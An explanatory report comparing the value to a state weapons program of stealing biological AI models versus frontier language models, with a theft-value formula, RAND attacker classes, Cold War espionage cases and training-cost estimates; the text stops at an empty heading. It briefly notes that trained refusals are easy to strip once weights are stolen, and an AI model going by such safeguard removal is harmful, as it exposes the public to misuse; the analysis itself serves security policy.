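# Training Cost and the Value of Stealing Biological Models Compared with Frontier Language Models

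## What does a thief gain by copying a model's weights?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the file that stores them can run the model without its developer. AI companies and governments worry about the theft of weights for commercial and military reasons, including the risk that a state might steal a model to help it develop biological weapons. Discussions of that risk involve two kinds of model. Biological models learn mainly from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predict or design molecules or genomes. Frontier language models are the most capable general-purpose models. They learn mainly from text and code, and can carry out long tasks on a computer.

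A thief who copies a model's weights saves only what it would otherwise have spent, which can differ greatly from what the model cost to build. Suppose that a government weapons program steals a biological model that cost its makers a few million dollars and a language model that cost hundreds of millions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives the latter figure for a leading system (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). If a similar biological model is free to download, the program has saved nothing by stealing one. If no one else has built anything like it, and the program's own scientists would need years to do so, the stolen copy could be worth a great deal. If the program never meant to train a frontier language model and would have made do with a free one, it has gained the difference in ability between the two, not several hundred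 million dollars.

### Weights, training and computing power

Both kinds of model are neural networks, which pass data through layers of small calculating units. A weight is the strength of one connection between two units. In a typical training run, software gives the network an example with something missing, compares the network's prediction with the real answer, and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction is slightly closer. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Training works in much the same way for text and biology. *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025) describes one common version, in which the model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The item can be a piece of a word or a letter of DNA.

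Developers measure training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. They often pay for it by the GPU-hour, which is one hour of use of a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. Training RoseTTAFold, a free model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only eight GPUs running for four weeks, or 5,376 GPU-hours. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) puts the total at no more than 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the bill at about $10,000, or just under two dollars per GPU-hour. Companies that train leading general-purpose models run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues. A hundred thousand chips running for two months would make 144 million GPU-hours, and today's chips are far faster than the ones that trained RoseTTAFold.

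Running a finished model, called inference, takes much less computation than training it. The computer loads the weights and does a comparatively short calculation on the user's input to produce the output. The hardware required depends on the model's size. RoseTTAFold has 130 million weights. At two bytes each, a common format, they fill about a quarter of a gigabyte, and one ordinary GPU can hold them. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly has about 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes in the same format. They fit on a single hard drive, but running the model takes a cluster because even a large AI chip holds only hundreds of gigabytes.

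Some developers give their weights away. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access, from models no outsider can use to projects that publish everything. Between these are models available through chat windows or programming interfaces, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The few projects at the open end also publish their training data and code. An open-weight release is permanent because no one can recall the copies people have saved.

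No one needs to steal an open-weight model, so what a thief gains from a closed one depends on how much better it is than the open ones. Most biological models are open-weight. The best language models are closed, but Bengio and colleagues estimated that, as of late 2025, they led the best open-weight models by less than a year on prominent tests. Many of the strong open-weight language models are Chinese, and researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States.

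### The two kinds of model

A biological model takes in strings of letters that stand for proteins, DNA or RNA, or sometimes the three-dimensional positions of a molecule's atoms. Hie distinguishes between predictive models, which turn one type of biological data into another, design models, which propose new molecules, and foundation models, which learn general patterns from very large datasets so that other researchers can adapt them. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is probably the best-known predictive model. It takes the order of the amino acids in a protein and predicts the shape into which the chain folds.

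Most users of biological models are scientists. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead judged that novices were unlikely to use such models successfully because doing so takes both scientific knowledge and programming skill.

Anyone who can write a request can use a frontier language model, which takes in text, code and often images, and produces mainly text and code. When it works as an agent, with permission to use tools and act over many steps, it can do a job instead of just describing how. For example, a plant scientist might give an agent a folder of greenhouse measurements. The agent could write a program to analyze them, run it, find that one column is in the wrong units, correct the program and return a chart.

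Agents built on language models can now operate biological models on a user's behalf, so a thief interested in biology might want a language model partly to operate the biological ones. Bengio and colleagues think this lets people with less skill use biological models, but they found little research on how much difference it makes.

### What a copy gives, and what it leaves out

A company that keeps its model closed runs it on its own computers, so it can scan customers' requests for signs of misuse, put filters around the model, and close accounts. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. When a thief runs the model on its own machines, no one else can see the requests or cut off access. Filters that run as separate software on the company's servers do not come with the weights, and Bengio and colleagues report that the trained refusals are much easier to remove once the user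 holds the weights. The thief can also retrain the model on its own data as much as it likes, whereas a company that sells retraining does it on its own servers and under its own rules. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale.

The value of these freedoms depends heavily on which kind of model the thief took. For a frontier language model, they may be the main reason to steal it. A government can probably pay for ordinary access to a closed model, through a front company if necessary. But it cannot buy unsupervised use, and a weapons program has a strong interest in secrecy because its questions would reveal what it is working on.

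The gain looks much smaller for biological models. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards, so a thief would usually have little supervision to escape. The exceptions are models whose developers restrict access. Google DeepMind, for example, shares its protein-design model AlphaProteo only with selected researchers, so a copy would give a thief access they could not otherwise get.

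A copy of the weights does not include the training data, the training code, or the records of failed experiments. *AI Security Priorities* says that an adversary with stolen weights can replicate a model's capabilities while "bypassing the underlying research entirely". This saves the thief a great deal of work, but the thief gets the product of the research without the understanding needed to build the next model. The copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the original developer and the makers of free models keep improving theirs. If the developer left sensitive data out of training, the copy also lacks whatever the model would have learned from it.

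Copying a biological model's weights gives a thief only the part of the design process that happens on a computer. The designs still have to be tested in a laboratory, where many of them fail. In the usual cycle, as Hie describes it, one model generates candidates, another picks out the promising ones, experimenters test those, and the results may be used to improve the models.

A thief who steals a large language model also needs chips to run it. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. This seems right, but a weapons program would only need to serve a few dozen scientists, which takes far fewer chips than serving many millions of users. A chip shortage would hinder the program mainly if it wanted to run many agents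 at once or retrain the model heavily.

### A state program as the thief

The thief that matters here is a state weapons program with trained scientists, laboratories and a budget. Lone novices, the focus of much of the public debate about AI and biology, are unlikely to steal closed weights. States have the best intelligence services. The research institute RAND grades security by the strongest attacker it should stop, and its top level is for the most capable states.

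States are also better placed to use what they steal. In 2023 Moulange and colleagues expected misuse of biological design tools to come first from well-resourced and technically competent actors, such as those tied to state weapons programs, because biological agents are hard to make and deliver. This was a forecast, as they knew of no publicly recorded attempt to misuse such a tool.

The value of a stolen model depends on who steals it. A novice would gain most from a model that substitutes for missing expertise. A state program already has experts and laboratories, so it is less hindered by most of what a copy lacks. But those resources also give it alternatives to theft. It can download a free model or pay its own people to build one, which is quite feasible when the original took eight chips and four weeks to train. For such a program, theft mostly saves time and money and only sometimes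 provides something it couldn't otherwise get. Novices could also benefit if the stolen weights later leak or the state passes them on, since anyone might then obtain a copy.

### Known thefts of weights

Bengio and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. But they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and they point to other breaches at leading companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The lack of public cases is also fairly weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, because a competent intelligence service tries not to leave traces and a victim may never find out.

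At least one case since then comes close. Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October 2026. On November 9 it confirmed that intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) specifies that these were incomplete model weights. The company described unauthorized access to the files, so it is not certain that anyone copied the weights. It was also slow to learn the extent of the damage. Its first notice, on October 9, reported no sign that model data had leaked, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

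The intruders look more like criminals seeking money than a weapons program. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators traced the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group, and that Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of "LLMJacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to language models. The criminals resell that access, and some victims have run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. So the thieves mainly gained running time on other people's chips, which a copy of the weights does not provide. None of the coverage mentions a frontier language model or a biological model among the files.

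Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is easy to confuse with stealing weights. A company that distills a model sends it a very large number of questions, usually through the ordinary paid service, and trains its own model on the answers without ever obtaining the original weights. The company has to pay for the training, and the imitation may fall short of the original. The original model's developer can also look for the traffic and close the accounts. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

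## How can the value of a theft be measured?

A state program that cannot steal a closed model can still use the best free model or build an equivalent. The value of a theft is how much more the program gains from the stolen model than from the better of these options.

### The thief's gain

Let V be what the closed model is worth to a weapons program over the model's useful life. The program sells nothing, so "worth" here means the most it would pay out of its own budget. Let F be what the best free substitute is worth on the same scale, or zero if no usable substitute exists. The stolen model's advantage, A, is V − F.

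A program that rebuilds the model ends up with the same one, but it pays the replication cost, R, which covers data, staff and failed attempts as well as computing. It can use the free model until the rebuild is finished, so in that time it misses only the better model's advantage over the free one, T. Rebuilding therefore leaves it with V − R − T.

Theft gives the program V straight away. Without theft it would get F or V − R − T, whichever is larger. The gain is the difference:

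V − max(F, V − R − T) = min(A, R + T)

In words, the gain is the smaller of two amounts: the advantage over the best free substitute, and the replication cost plus the value of the rebuild time saved. Subtracting C, the cost and risk of the theft, leaves:

net gain = min(A, R + T) − C

This is an upper limit, because a program may have cheaper options than these two, such as paying for ordinary access. A program that rebuilds a model also gains know-how that it wouldn't get from copying one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that know-how can improve several generations of models, but only for someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

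R is the easiest of these quantities to estimate, which is probably why people quote it so often when discussing theft. But R affects the result only when R + T is smaller than A.

### Two worked cases

The figures here are illustrative, and only the rough size of the training costs is realistic. Suppose that a biological model's training run cost $4 million, and that a program would need one year and $6 million to rebuild it, including staff and failed attempts. The best free model is poor, so the program would pay $3 million a year to have the closed model instead, for the four years before the closed model goes out of date. A is then $12 million and R + T is $9 million, so the gain is $9 million. If the theft costs $2 million, including an allowance for the risk of getting caught, the net gain is $7 million.

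A language model might cost $3 billion and take two years to replicate, counting the research as well as the final training run. If the program would pay $200 million a year for three years to have it instead of the best free model, A is $600 million and R + T is $3.4 billion. The gain is therefore $600 million, less than a fifth of R + T. Doubling the replication cost to $6 billion would not change the gain, because the program would never have paid either amount. In the biological case, however, each extra dollar of replication cost adds a dollar to the gain, until the gain reaches $12 million.

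Now suppose someone releases a good open-weight model of each kind. The program would then pay only $250,000 a year for what the closed biological model adds. It would pay $60 million for what the closed language model adds, but for only one year, because free models soon match it. In both cases, the free model reduces the value of the theft to less than the theft costs.

| Illustrative figures, in $ million | Advantage over best free model (A) | Replication cost plus time saved (R + T) | Gain | Cost and risk of theft (C) | Net gain |
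|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological model, poor free substitute | 12 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Biological model, good free substitute | 1 | 6.25 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Language model, poor free substitute | 600 | 3,400 | 600 | 100 | 500 |
| Language model, good free substitute | 60 | 3,060 | 60 | 100 | −40 |

A is the weak point, because no one outside a weapons program knows what it would pay for a better model, and the program may not know until it has tried one. A government that believed a language model would determine whether its weapon worked might value the model at far more than $3.4 billion, in which case the replication cost would limit the value of the theft.

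### The defender's loss

A defender, whether the developer or a government acting for the public, has a different sum to do. To the defender, a security measure is worth:

(probability that it prevents the theft) × (extra expected harm the theft would cause)

The probability covers only thefts that would succeed without the measure and fail with it. The extra harm is the expected harm if the program gets the model, minus the expected harm if it must use its next-best alternative. The calculation does not include the thief's savings.

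The biological model with the poor free substitute was worth a net $7 million to the thief. If its theft would raise the chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion by one in 10,000, the extra expected harm is $100 million. A measure that lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points is therefore worth $20 million to the public, almost three times the thief's net gain. The one in 10,000 is pure assumption, and the measure's value is proportional to it. If the program would otherwise rebuild the model within a year, the extra harm is only what comes from having the model up to a year sooner.

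Conversely, a weapons program might steal the language model and use it mostly for routine programming and paperwork. That help would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars but would have little effect on the danger from the program's weapons. The developer would have commercial reasons to prevent the theft, but protecting the public from a biological attack would be a weak reason.

Harm to third parties further widens the gap between the thief's gain and the defender's loss. If the stolen weights leak to people who could never have rebuilt the model, the thief gains nothing from the leak, but the resulting harm could make up most of the defender's loss.

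The two measures do agree when an equally good model is already free, because both fall to roughly zero. Securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, according to the scope chapter of RAND's main study of weight security (2024). The value of a theft is harder to measure when the free model is nearly as good, or good enough for a state's experts but not for anyone else.

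### What the theft itself costs

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) also gives the best public basis for estimating C. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer, from tricking employees to armed break-ins, and sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with a rough budget for a single operation. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the classes one for one.

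| Class | Rough size of the operation | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Level that should stop most of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skills, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
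| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, for a year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts, for several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

The study defines SL5 more weakly than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged that no one could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that developing the necessary measures might take around five years. The first factor in the defender's product may therefore be small against OC5, however large the harm.

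At these budgets, stealing a biological model looks like a poor alternative to rebuilding it. A standard state operation at the $10 million limit costs more than twice as much as a $4 million training run. RoseTTAFold cost about $10,000 to train, which is no more than the budget of a single professional hacker. Theft looks more worthwhile for a frontier language model, because even a $1 billion operation costs less than the billions a developer spends on the model and the research behind it.

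But the comparison overstates what a state pays. The budgets are upper limits. More importantly, as Nevo and colleagues note, a state with an established cyber force already has the staff, the infrastructure and a stock of software flaws to exploit. It can use these many times, so the marginal cost of one more attack is far below the full cost. The main constraint may be the number of operations a state can run. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones, so a top-priority operation against a protein model uses capacity that could have gone to another target.

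The defender's choices also affect C. If a university laboratory protects a model only to SL1, a $10,000 operation may be enough to steal it. Even the theft in the second row of the earlier table would then be profitable, since the thief spends $10,000 for an advantage worth $1 million. A good free substitute limits what a thief can gain, but stealing a barely protected model can still be rational.

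### Secrecy

The risk in C includes the information a failed theft would reveal. A developer that catches an intruder copying a particular biological model learns that someone wants it, and investigators may work out who. A small training run carries much less risk, because one the size of RoseTTAFold's would not stand out at any university or company. Downloading a free model is even less likely to be noticed. The need for secrecy is therefore a reason not to steal a biological model that the program could easily rebuild.

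For a frontier language model, by contrast, theft is easier to conceal than training, because copying a file is much less conspicuous than running tens of thousands of chips, with the buildings and power supply they need. Theft is also less likely to become public than the known cases suggest. Many of the national security experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

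A closed country can still keep a large project secret. In the late 1940s, the United States knew very little about the enormous Soviet atomic bomb project. The historian David Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the first Soviet test, in August 1949, might have stayed secret if the Americans had not set up a long-range detection system in time.

### East German industrial espionage

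No one can observe A, R or T for a secret program today, so the best tests of the measure come from past thefts whose records are now open. East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information its informants in the West sent home, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) use this database to estimate that, without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

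The working-paper version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes a database of 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. The economists used the Stasi's keywords to assign the items to 16 industries. They checked whether industries that received more stolen information, relative to their output, closed more of the productivity gap with West Germany over the next three years. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital do not explain. They adjusted for each industry's starting gap and for patent applications, which stood in for ordinary research.

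The estimate could be biased if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, or about to fall behind. Glitz and Meyersson therefore used only the variation that came from informants already in place in 1970 or, separately, from informants who stopped reporting, often perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate. Glitz and Meyersson also ran the same test on 18 other developed countries, which had not received the secrets, and found no comparable catching up.

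These results support subtracting what the thief would have achieved without the theft. Industries that received more stolen information went on to file fewer patents, so espionage seems to have replaced some of East Germany's own research. In the working paper's simulation, whose totals the economists later revised, East Germany would have done more research without the spying, and this would have made up roughly a quarter of the lost ground. Ignoring that extra research would overstate the value of the stolen information.

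Most of the gain came from a small number of items. The Stasi graded its material, and the under 3% of graded items that it marked "very valuable" had by far the largest effect. Items graded low in value also showed some effect, while the middling ones showed none. Espionage helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. In those furthest behind, Glitz and Meyersson could not distinguish the effect from zero. They suggest that East German engineers needed a certain level of skill to use what they received. Weights are easier to use than a stolen chip design, but a program would still need competent scientists to make good use of a biological model's output.

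The theft was also cheap compared with its benefit, which the economists put at around 7.3 billion Deutsche marks in 1988. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence service gave its annual operating budget in the late 1980s as about 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million Deutsche marks. Glitz and Meyersson advise caution with such figures, and the budget may leave out a lot. But it would have to be too low by a factor of a hundred or more to change the conclusion.

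West German productivity showed no measurable loss, probably because the two countries' firms hardly competed in the same markets. The thief therefore gained a lot at almost no economic loss to the victim. The study did not cover any military loss to the West.

East Germany did not overtake other countries by spying. Its spies targeted electronics far more than any other sector, yet its productivity gap with West Germany in electronics still widened between 1972 and 1989. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as saying that espionage is "a way to keep up", not a strategy for becoming a world leader, and the same limit applies to stealing a model.

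### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet bomb is closer to the case of a weapons program, and historians have mostly estimated how much time spying saved rather than how much money. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a fairly detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet designers copied it for their first test. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, said in an interview recounted in Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017) that spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most". History Today's *Catching Fuchs* includes one estimate that Fuchs brought the bomb forward by six months to two years. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates that all the Western scientists who passed on secrets together saved about two years. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reported Holloway's less precise estimate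 of months or even years.

These estimates can't be tested, and some of the people who made them had a stake in the answer. In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed much of the credit, and the scientists, angered, published records of their own work in reply. Even so, most of the estimates fall between six months and two years, a short time for what may be the most famous technological theft in history.

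One reason is that the Soviet Union could have built the bomb anyway. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway describes a strong community of physicists who had worked out before the German invasion of 1941 that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of uranium. He thinks they would have succeeded without the intelligence, though more slowly. In the terms used above, R + T was finite, and most of the gain was in T. Stalin valued that time highly, since he told the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense.

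The other reason is that the design was only one of the things the project lacked. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb by 1947, but trouble producing plutonium helped delay it. At the end of the war, a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this alone saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

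So T should include only time saved on the steps that hold a program up. A finished weapon design is worth little while the program is still waiting for uranium. Likewise, a stolen biological model speeds up a weapons program only if molecule design is delaying it. If laboratory testing or production is causing the delay, the program may lose almost no time by taking a year to rebuild the model while the other work goes on.

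Stolen information can even set a thief back. Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which turned out not to work. According to Holloway, Soviet scientists kept trying to build a weapon based on them until early 1954, while the first hydrogen bomb they tested, in 1953, was their own design. A thief may also distrust accurate information. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who later ran the project, suspected that an accurate British report was a trap, which is partly why Moscow did nothing with it when it arrived in 1941. A thief with a model's weights can avoid much of this uncertainty by running the model on problems with known answers.

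## What does it cost to train a biological model?

A program that rebuilds a closed model has to pay the replication cost, R. Chip time is one part of R, and outsiders can estimate it fairly well because developers often publish the two numbers that largely determine it, the number of weights in the model and the amount of data it was trained on. Chip time costs a few million dollars for the largest biological models and under a hundred dollars for some small ones.

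### From FLOP to dollars

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models and the computation behind them, converts FLOP into money with a short formula. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give it in this form:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour of training. Dividing the total FLOP by this number gives the GPU-hours, and multiplying those by the price per GPU-hour gives the cost in dollars.

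If the developer has not published the total FLOP used in training, a common estimate is 6 × weights × tokens. A token is one item of training data, which in a biological model is usually one DNA letter or one amino acid. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per weight to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, bringing the total to about six. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule for protein models.

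The peak speed is how fast the chip could calculate if it never had to wait. Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the figure for 16-bit calculations on Nvidia's H100 and H800 chips. For a model whose developer used less precise 8-bit numbers, they raise it to 1.513 × 10¹⁵, which lowers the estimated cost by about a third if nothing else changes.

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for ordinary training. They chose a low range because they were studying Chinese companies and the H800, which has slower memory and connections than the H100, so a well-run H100 cluster might do better.

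Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The market in late 2026 is at the top of that range. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices had risen 40% by the spring. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals was $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index gives more weight to large rentals, so it is probably closer to what a customer training a big model would pay. By November 28, the H100 price was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). It may fall, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports that sellers now have unsold servers.

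Newer chips do not necessarily make training cheaper. Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in the same week, so it must do more than three times as much work per hour as an H100 to lower the cost of training.

The estimates below assume $2 an hour and 30% utilization unless otherwise noted. Using the November price instead would raise them by about half.

### Evo 2

Evo 2 is a good model to work through because its developers published almost everything about it. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, built it with Nvidia and several universities and released it in February 2025. It learned to predict the next letter of DNA from more than 128,000 genomes, and scientists can use it, for example, to judge which mutations in a breast cancer gene are likely to be harmful. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with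 Evo 2*, put its size at 40.3 billion weights and its training data at 9.3 trillion tokens. The calculation then runs:

6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP

9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 3,600 ≈ 1.07 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour

2.25 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.07 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2.1 million GPU-hours

2.1 million × $2 ≈ $4.2 million

On 2,048 chips, 2.1 million GPU-hours takes about six weeks. Denain and Wu's ranges for utilization and price give the following spread:

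| Utilization | GPU-hours | Weeks on 2,048 chips | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2.00 | Cost at $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.2 million | 12 | $6.3 million | $8.4 million | $12.6 million |
| 30% | 2.1 million | 6 | $3.2 million | $4.2 million | $6.3 million |
| 35% | 1.8 million | 5 | $2.7 million | $3.6 million | $5.4 million |

The published paper also gives a figure of 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two numbers agree to three digits, so Brixi and colleagues almost certainly used the same multiplication. They mention that their estimate ignores the length of the DNA sequences. Length matters because some parts of the model compare each letter with many others, and the number of comparisons grows quickly as sequences get longer. Evo 2 can take in a million letters at once, but 7.7 trillion of its 9.3 trillion training tokens came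 in stretches of 8,192 letters or fewer, so the missing operations probably do not change the total much.

Records of chip time are a better test because they do not require an assumption about utilization. Training took "several months" on more than 2,000 H100s, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). Three months on 2,000 chips is 4.3 million GPU-hours, twice the estimate above. That would cost $8.6 million at $2 an hour and mean utilization was only about 15%. However, those months may include interruptions, test runs and training of the smaller version of Evo 2, which needed only about 4% as much computation as the larger one.

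The gap is wider for Evo 1, the previous model in the series. Brixi and colleagues list its training compute as 1.26 × 10²² FLOP, or 11,800 GPU-hours and $24,000 by the formula. The review *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* reports that training took two weeks on 64 GPUs and another two weeks on 128. That is about 64,500 GPU-hours, or $129,000 at $2 an hour, more than five times the estimate. Slower chips might explain part of the difference, and so might Evo 1's long sequences, which could run to 131,000 letters.

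So 30% looks optimistic for a research team training a new kind of model, and $4 million is probably near the low end for Evo 2. The chip time would more likely cost a paying customer between $4 million and $10 million. Nvidia was a partner in the project, so Arc may have paid less.

### Small protein models

Most biological models are far cheaper to train than Evo 2. *Evolutionary profiles for protein fitness prediction* reports that EvoIF, which predicts how mutations affect a protein's function, took about five hours to train on four H800s. That is 20 GPU-hours, or about $40. EvoIF runs on top of two finished open-weight models, which its developers left unchanged, and they trained only the parts that connect and interpret them. The $40 excludes what other teams had already spent on those models. A state program would save money in the same way if it built its own model on free ones.

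Nathan Frey and colleagues at the biotechnology company Genentech trained a protein model from scratch in 24 GPU-hours, or about $48. Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training* reports that it predicted the effects of mutations about as well as ESM-3B, the three-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, an older open model. Training ESM-3B took more than 15,000 times as many GPU-hours, or at least 360,000.

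The ratio exaggerates the saving. Cheng and colleagues report that the ESM-2 models each trained on nearly a trillion tokens, so by the formula ESM-3B needed about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. Today's chips could do that in 17,000 GPU-hours for $34,000, so most of the 360,000 hours probably reflect older hardware. Frey's model is still about 700 times cheaper than the $34,000 run, but this comparison covers only one kind of task, and a program that needed a model for another task could not assume the same result.

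Valence Labs also describes work by the company Nostrum Biodiscovery, which trained a model of only 35 million weights on a reduced set of protein data. After a single pass through the data, the model's perplexity was similar to that of the largest version of ESM-2, which has 15 billion weights, and xTrimo, which has 100 billion. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the amino acid it has to predict. The test is convenient, but two models can predict missing amino acids equally well and still differ in how useful they are for designing proteins.

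Cheng and colleagues, at the company BioMap and Tsinghua University, studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more data. They trained more than 300 protein models, with between 3.5 million and 10.7 billion weights, on 939 million sequences from public databases. Their main analysis used about 260 of these training runs, each with one of seven fixed amounts of computation from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP.

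By the formula, the smallest of those runs cost about $2 and the largest $1,900. If Cheng and colleagues divided the 260 runs evenly among the seven amounts of computation, the whole set cost about $100,000, and it cannot have cost more than $500,000. They then tested their conclusions by training two large models with the same amounts of computation that other developers had used for ESM-3B and ProGen2-xlarge, another protein model. The new models did better on a range of tasks. Their method is public, so a team starting today can train a better model than ESM-3B for about the same $34,000, without paying for the experiments.

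The study also helps explain why no one has spent $100 million on a protein model. In the fitted curves, ten times as much computation lowers the model's prediction error by only about 6% or 7.5%, depending on the training method. Data is also a limit. When the researchers trained a larger model repeatedly on one commonly used database, one method gave diminishing returns and the other led the model to memorize its training data. To avoid these problems, they had to assemble a dataset about ten times larger. A developer with a huge budget would run short of useful public protein data before running short of chips.

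### The largest protein models

The protein models closest in size to Evo 2 are xTrimo and EvolutionaryScale's ESM3. They matter more here than Evo 2 because Brixi and colleagues list the largest versions of both as closed, whereas anyone can download Evo 2.

ESM3 has 98 billion weights and took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which comes to about a million GPU-hours and $2 million. Across the full range of Denain and Wu's assumptions, the cost is $1.3 million to $6 million. The estimate for xTrimo, at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, is $1.1 million. One pass through the 771 billion tokens in the same list would account for less than half of ESM3's stated FLOP, which suggests that the model went through its data more than twice and that a cost estimate based on dataset size alone would be far too low.

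In May 2026 the nonprofit Biohub (2026) released the newest large protein model, ESMC, and made it freely available together with a tool for predicting structures and designing proteins. ESMC learned from about 2.8 billion protein sequences. The announcement has no figure for compute or cost, but a rough estimate is possible. The proteins in Cheng's dataset average about 207 amino acids, and at that length 2.8 billion sequences would be around 580 billion tokens. If ESMC were as big as ESM3, one pass through that data would cost about $640,000 and five passes about $3.2 million. ESMC would have to be a good deal larger than ESM3, or train for much longer, to cost more than Evo 2.

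The table compares these models on one scale. Chip time marked "recorded" comes from the training itself, while chip time marked "calculated" comes from the formula, assuming 30% utilization, so the calculated figures are more likely to be too low.

| Model | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoIF, built on free models | 20 | $40 | Recorded |
| Genentech's one-day model | 24 | $48 | Recorded |
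| Largest of Cheng's 260 test runs | 940 | $1,900 | Calculated |
| RoseTTAFold | 5,400 | $11,000 | Recorded |
| ESM-3B, on today's chips | 17,000 | $34,000 | Calculated |
| Evo 1 | 64,500 | $129,000 | Recorded |
| xTrimo | 560,000 | $1.1 million | Calculated |
| ESM3 | 1 million | $2 million | Calculated |
| Evo 2 | 2.1 million | $4.2 million | Calculated |

### Growth in training compute

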